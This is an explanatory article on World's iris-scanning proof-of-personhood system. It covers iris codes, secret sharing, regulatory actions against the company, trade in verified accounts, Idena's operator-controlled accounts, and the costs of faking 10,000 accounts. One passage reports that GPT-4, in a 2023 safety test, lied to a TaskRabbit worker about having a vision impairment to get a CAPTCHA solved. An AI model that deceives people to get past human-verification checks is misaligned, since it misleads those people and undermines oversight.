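
1. The person visits an Orb, a camera about the size of a football, which photographs their face and eyes and checks that they are alive. It does not ask for a name.
2. The Orb turns the pattern of each iris into an iris code of 12,800 ones and zeros, as Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, explain. It also marks any parts that eyelashes hide.
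3. The system compares the new code with every code it already has, and counts the share of visible digits that differ. For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two places out of eight, or 25%. If the share is low enough, the system concludes that it has seen this eye before and refuses a second World ID.
4. The Orb sends encrypted copies of the images and codes to the person's phone and deletes its own, according to Tools for Humanity.
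5. When a site asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that its owner has enrolled, with a code that only that site will see. The site can't learn the iris code or recognise the person elsewhere, according to WorldDAO's copy of World's white paper.

World has to keep some data about everyone's eyes to recognise people who come back for a second World ID, so it splits the iris codes between organisations. If one number in a code is 7, the Orb could pick two pieces at random, say 4 and 8, and make the third piece 5, because 4 + 8 + 5 = 17 and the arithmetic keeps only the last digit. In one scheme that Bloemen and colleagues describe, three organisations each hold two of the three pieces. None can work out the 7 alone, but together they can compare codes without reassembling them. The protection depends on the organisations not colluding, because any two could reassemble the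 codes.

World has strengthened this arrangement since launch. In May 2024 it moved its iris codes into a split system and deleted the old one, according to Biometric Update. Least Authority's *World* (2024), a security audit, records a later move from two sets of computers to three. Outside bodies have run them since 2025, and Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) names the software company Nethermind and universities in Germany, South Korea and California. An American agency that obtained one university's pieces would probably need help from abroad to read any codes. Even with that help, it would have codes without names, but it could photograph a known activist's eyes and check whether that person had enrolled.

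The user's phone is a more likely target. World used to delete its images of users' eyes and faces by default, according to WorldDAO, but now keeps them on the user's phone. This gives users more control, but police who seize the phone may find the encrypted images.

The limit of one World ID per person also depends on the Orb working properly. In its white paper, World says it expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs. In an audit, Least Authority found a flaw in one component that could have allowed multiple sign-ups. A site cannot tell from a proof whether an Orb was working properly when it issued the World ID.

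### Zoom, banks and AI agents

World launched a package for banks and financial firms on 18 October 2026. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the package combines the World ID app, a check for Zoom calls and a tool for AI agents. World named the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among its design partners, but did not name any bank using the product. The Zoom check, in limited testing since April, became generally available the same day.

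On Zoom, a participant who passes a face check on their phone gets a blue badge. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), the badge signals that people are human and are who they claim to be, which goes further than proof of humanity. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. Employees may find it harder to refuse a scan there than at a shopping centre.

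In September, World also released a toolkit that lets people prove their age, their nationality or that they hold a valid identity document without revealing the rest of their data, according to The Block (2026). World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

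The tool for agents lets a person delegate their proofs to an AI agent, which can then present them to other platforms. These proofs show that a person authorized the agent, but not that the person is present.

### What regulators objected to

Regulators in several countries have stopped or restricted World's scanning, often because it paid people:

- Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, after crowds had queued in Nairobi for tokens worth about $50. In May 2025 its High Court ruled that World had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had used payment to induce consent. The court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days.
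- Brazil's data protection authority banned payment for iris scans in January 2025, because the law requires people to consent freely to the use of sensitive data. The authority later rejected the company's appeal and threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais.
- The Philippine privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data in the autumn of 2025. It also held that payment had undermined consent. The company said it complied with Philippine law.

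Spain's dispute with World was more about the data. In March 2024 its data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered World to stop collecting images of people's irises, eyes and faces for up to three months. The AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) cites complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. The company sued, and its data protection officer accused the agency of circumventing EU procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court*. Spain's National Court refused to lift the order because it put data protection ahead of what it considered the company's mainly economic interest, Diario Constitucional (2024) reports. World then introduced age checks and let people delete their iris codes, according to Poland's data protection authority, UODO.

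Bavaria's regulator leads oversight of World in the EU because the company's European headquarters are there. In December 2024 it ordered World to offer a deletion procedure that complied with EU law. World appealed, arguing that its data were anonymous.

The company made a similar argument in January 2026, when it told the Spanish agency that it would reopen in Barcelona. In its letter, reproduced in AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), it said that the new system worked "without transferring or storing special categories of personal data". The agency reasoned that a code made from someone's iris to establish that they are unique may well be biometric data, however World stores it. It also doubted that users fully controlled the data on their phones, since they could reach it only through the company's app. World's risk assessment had not established whether the scans were necessary and proportionate,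 which would include considering a method without biometrics.

The agency's warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law (PPC Land, 2026), but the company postponed its return to Spain, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

World's leaders expect people to get used to the Orb. Altman told a privacy conference that people need time to become comfortable with new technology, IAPP (2025) reported. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, compared the reaction to the Orb with early distrust of Apple's fingerprint reader. But Apple's reader checks a finger against the few prints stored on one phone, while World checks each newcomer's eyes against those of millions of people. The Spanish agency drew the same distinction and said checks against many people generally need much stronger justification.

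### Payment and consent

Paying people does not in itself invalidate their consent. Researchers pay volunteers in medical trials, and a ban on payment takes a choice away from people who may need the money. Fifty dollars could be worth a great deal to them. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) estimates a median wage for Indonesia, where World also recruited, at which $50 would be about 69 hours' pay.

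The regulators' objection is strongest where people take the money without understanding what they are giving up. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022, after interviewing people in six countries, that World's early recruiters had often failed to explain what data they collected. The risk also outlasts the payment, because people can't replace their irises if the data leak. For its return to Spain, World planned to offer subscriptions and other benefits instead of tokens, which might weaken the inducement but would not remove it.

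Payment also affects how well the system keeps out false accounts, because it attracts people who want the money but have no use for a World ID, and so have little reason not to sell theirs.

### Selling and renting a verified account

The trade in World accounts began before the official launch. In May 2023 TechCrunch reported that sellers in China were offering verified accounts for as little as $30. World acknowledged a few hundred cases in which one person signed up and another received the World ID. In September 2024 Singapore's government said police were investigating seven people suspected of trading World accounts and tokens.

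World has tried to make stolen and purchased accounts less useful. According to WorldDAO, a site can require a face check, and a stricter check requires the holder to return to an Orb. A buyer with only the seller's phone would fail both. But a seller whom the buyer still pays can show up and pass, so these checks may encourage people to rent out their accounts instead of selling them.

That is roughly what happened on Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in 2019 that aimed to give each person one account and one vote. Every one to three weeks, members had to log on at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Nobody could easily be in two sessions at once, and the AI systems of the time could not solve the puzzles. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) concluded that Idena "successfully provides a proof of personhood".

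Ohlhaver and colleagues, including Paula Berman, who co-wrote that paper, later found that bots had not got in, but that operators were paying people to solve the puzzles and controlling those people's accounts. One operator in Russia said he had found more than 500 people willing to do this, and one in Indonesia had more than 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators or groups controlled at least 40% of accounts and received almost half of the rewards.

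Idena had tried to prevent sales by locking up part of each member's earnings. A seller could cancel the account after a sale by withdrawing this money, which made buying accounts risky. Operators got round this by keeping people on as paid participants. Some groups may have been genuine cooperatives, since the network's records did not show what members had agreed to or how much they were paid. Two of the study's three authors hold Idena's currency, although its findings reflect poorly on the network.

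Idena's operators hired people to earn cryptocurrency, but someone who wanted to fake a crowd could hire people in the same way. AI could do some of the recruiting. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, and falsely said it had a vision impairment. Since February 2026, the website RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. Such agents could probably also pay someone to visit an Orb.

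World's delegation tool could make rented accounts harder to detect. Porcelli acknowledges that his design can't distinguish a proof someone has rented out from one they have lent to their own software, and World ID probably can't either.

### What 10,000 false accounts would cost

Suppose an operator wants 10,000 accounts on a site with no personhood check. Each account needs an email address, assumed to be free, and a solved CAPTCHA, at the 2010 price of $1 per thousand. Some sites also require a phone number, assumed to cost 25 cents.

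With a check, the site allows one account per person, so the operator needs 10,000 people. Each hired participant works for 15 minutes, which is Ohlhaver and colleagues' estimate for one Idena session, and is paid either the local median wage or Idena's full median reward of $14. The last row uses the 2023 price for World accounts. The table leaves out the cost of recruiters, equipment and accounts that the site detects.

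| How the operator gets the accounts | Cost per account | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No check, one CAPTCHA | $0.001 | $10 |
| No check, CAPTCHA and phone number | $0.251 | $2,510 |
| People hired at Indonesia's median wage ($0.72 an hour) | $0.18 | $1,800 |
| People hired at Russia's median wage ($2.18 an hour) | $0.545 | $5,450 |
| People paid Idena's median reward | $14 | $140,000 |
| World accounts bought at the 2023 price | $30 | $300,000 |

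The check makes false accounts between 180 and 30,000 times as expensive as with a CAPTCHA alone. But hiring the cheapest people costs less than buying the phone numbers. The costs in the two wage rows are probably too low for World, because an Orb visit could take hours and few people would travel for 18 cents. The $30 price may also be wrong, since it is more than three years old and 10,000 buyers' worth of demand could raise it.

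Repeated checks would raise the cost. If the site required 15 minutes of work every month, the Indonesian participants would cost $21,600 a year and those paid $14 each time would cost $1.68 million. But an operator can use the same people on many sites. Spread over 20 sites, the $300,000 comes to $15,000 per site. The separate codes that protect honest users' privacy would also stop those sites from noticing that they had the same 10,000 visitors.

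A spammer who earns a few cents per account would give up at almost any of these prices. So would most people who open new accounts to harass someone after a ban, unless they could easily borrow a relative's World ID. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars through one convincing account would still pay $30.

Governments could afford it too. According to the 2018 US indictment, the Russian operation that targeted Black Americans on Facebook had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016. Such an operation might find it harder to keep 10,000 recruits quiet than to pay them. An undercover police officer who needs only one account, as in Memphis, could verify it by scanning their own eyes.

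The check would also deter some people who don't intend to deceive anyone, probably including some whose communities have been under surveillance. Certain eye disorders can make iris recognition less accurate, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, so people who have them might have trouble enrolling even if they are willing. World's count of 18 million verified people doesn't show how many others were deterred or had trouble enrolling.
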